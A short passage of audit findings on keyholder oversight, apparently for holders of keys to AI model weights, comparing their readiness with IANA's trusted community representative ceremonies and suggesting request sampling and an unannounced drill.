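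- The keyholders have approved every request. The requests may all have been reasonable, so the auditor should read a sample and ask what information the keyholders had.
- Some keyholders have not proved within the past year that they still have their shares. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, recovery holders must also be able to reach an emergency ceremony at roughly 48 to 72 hours' notice. An unannounced drill would show whether weight keyholders could do the same.
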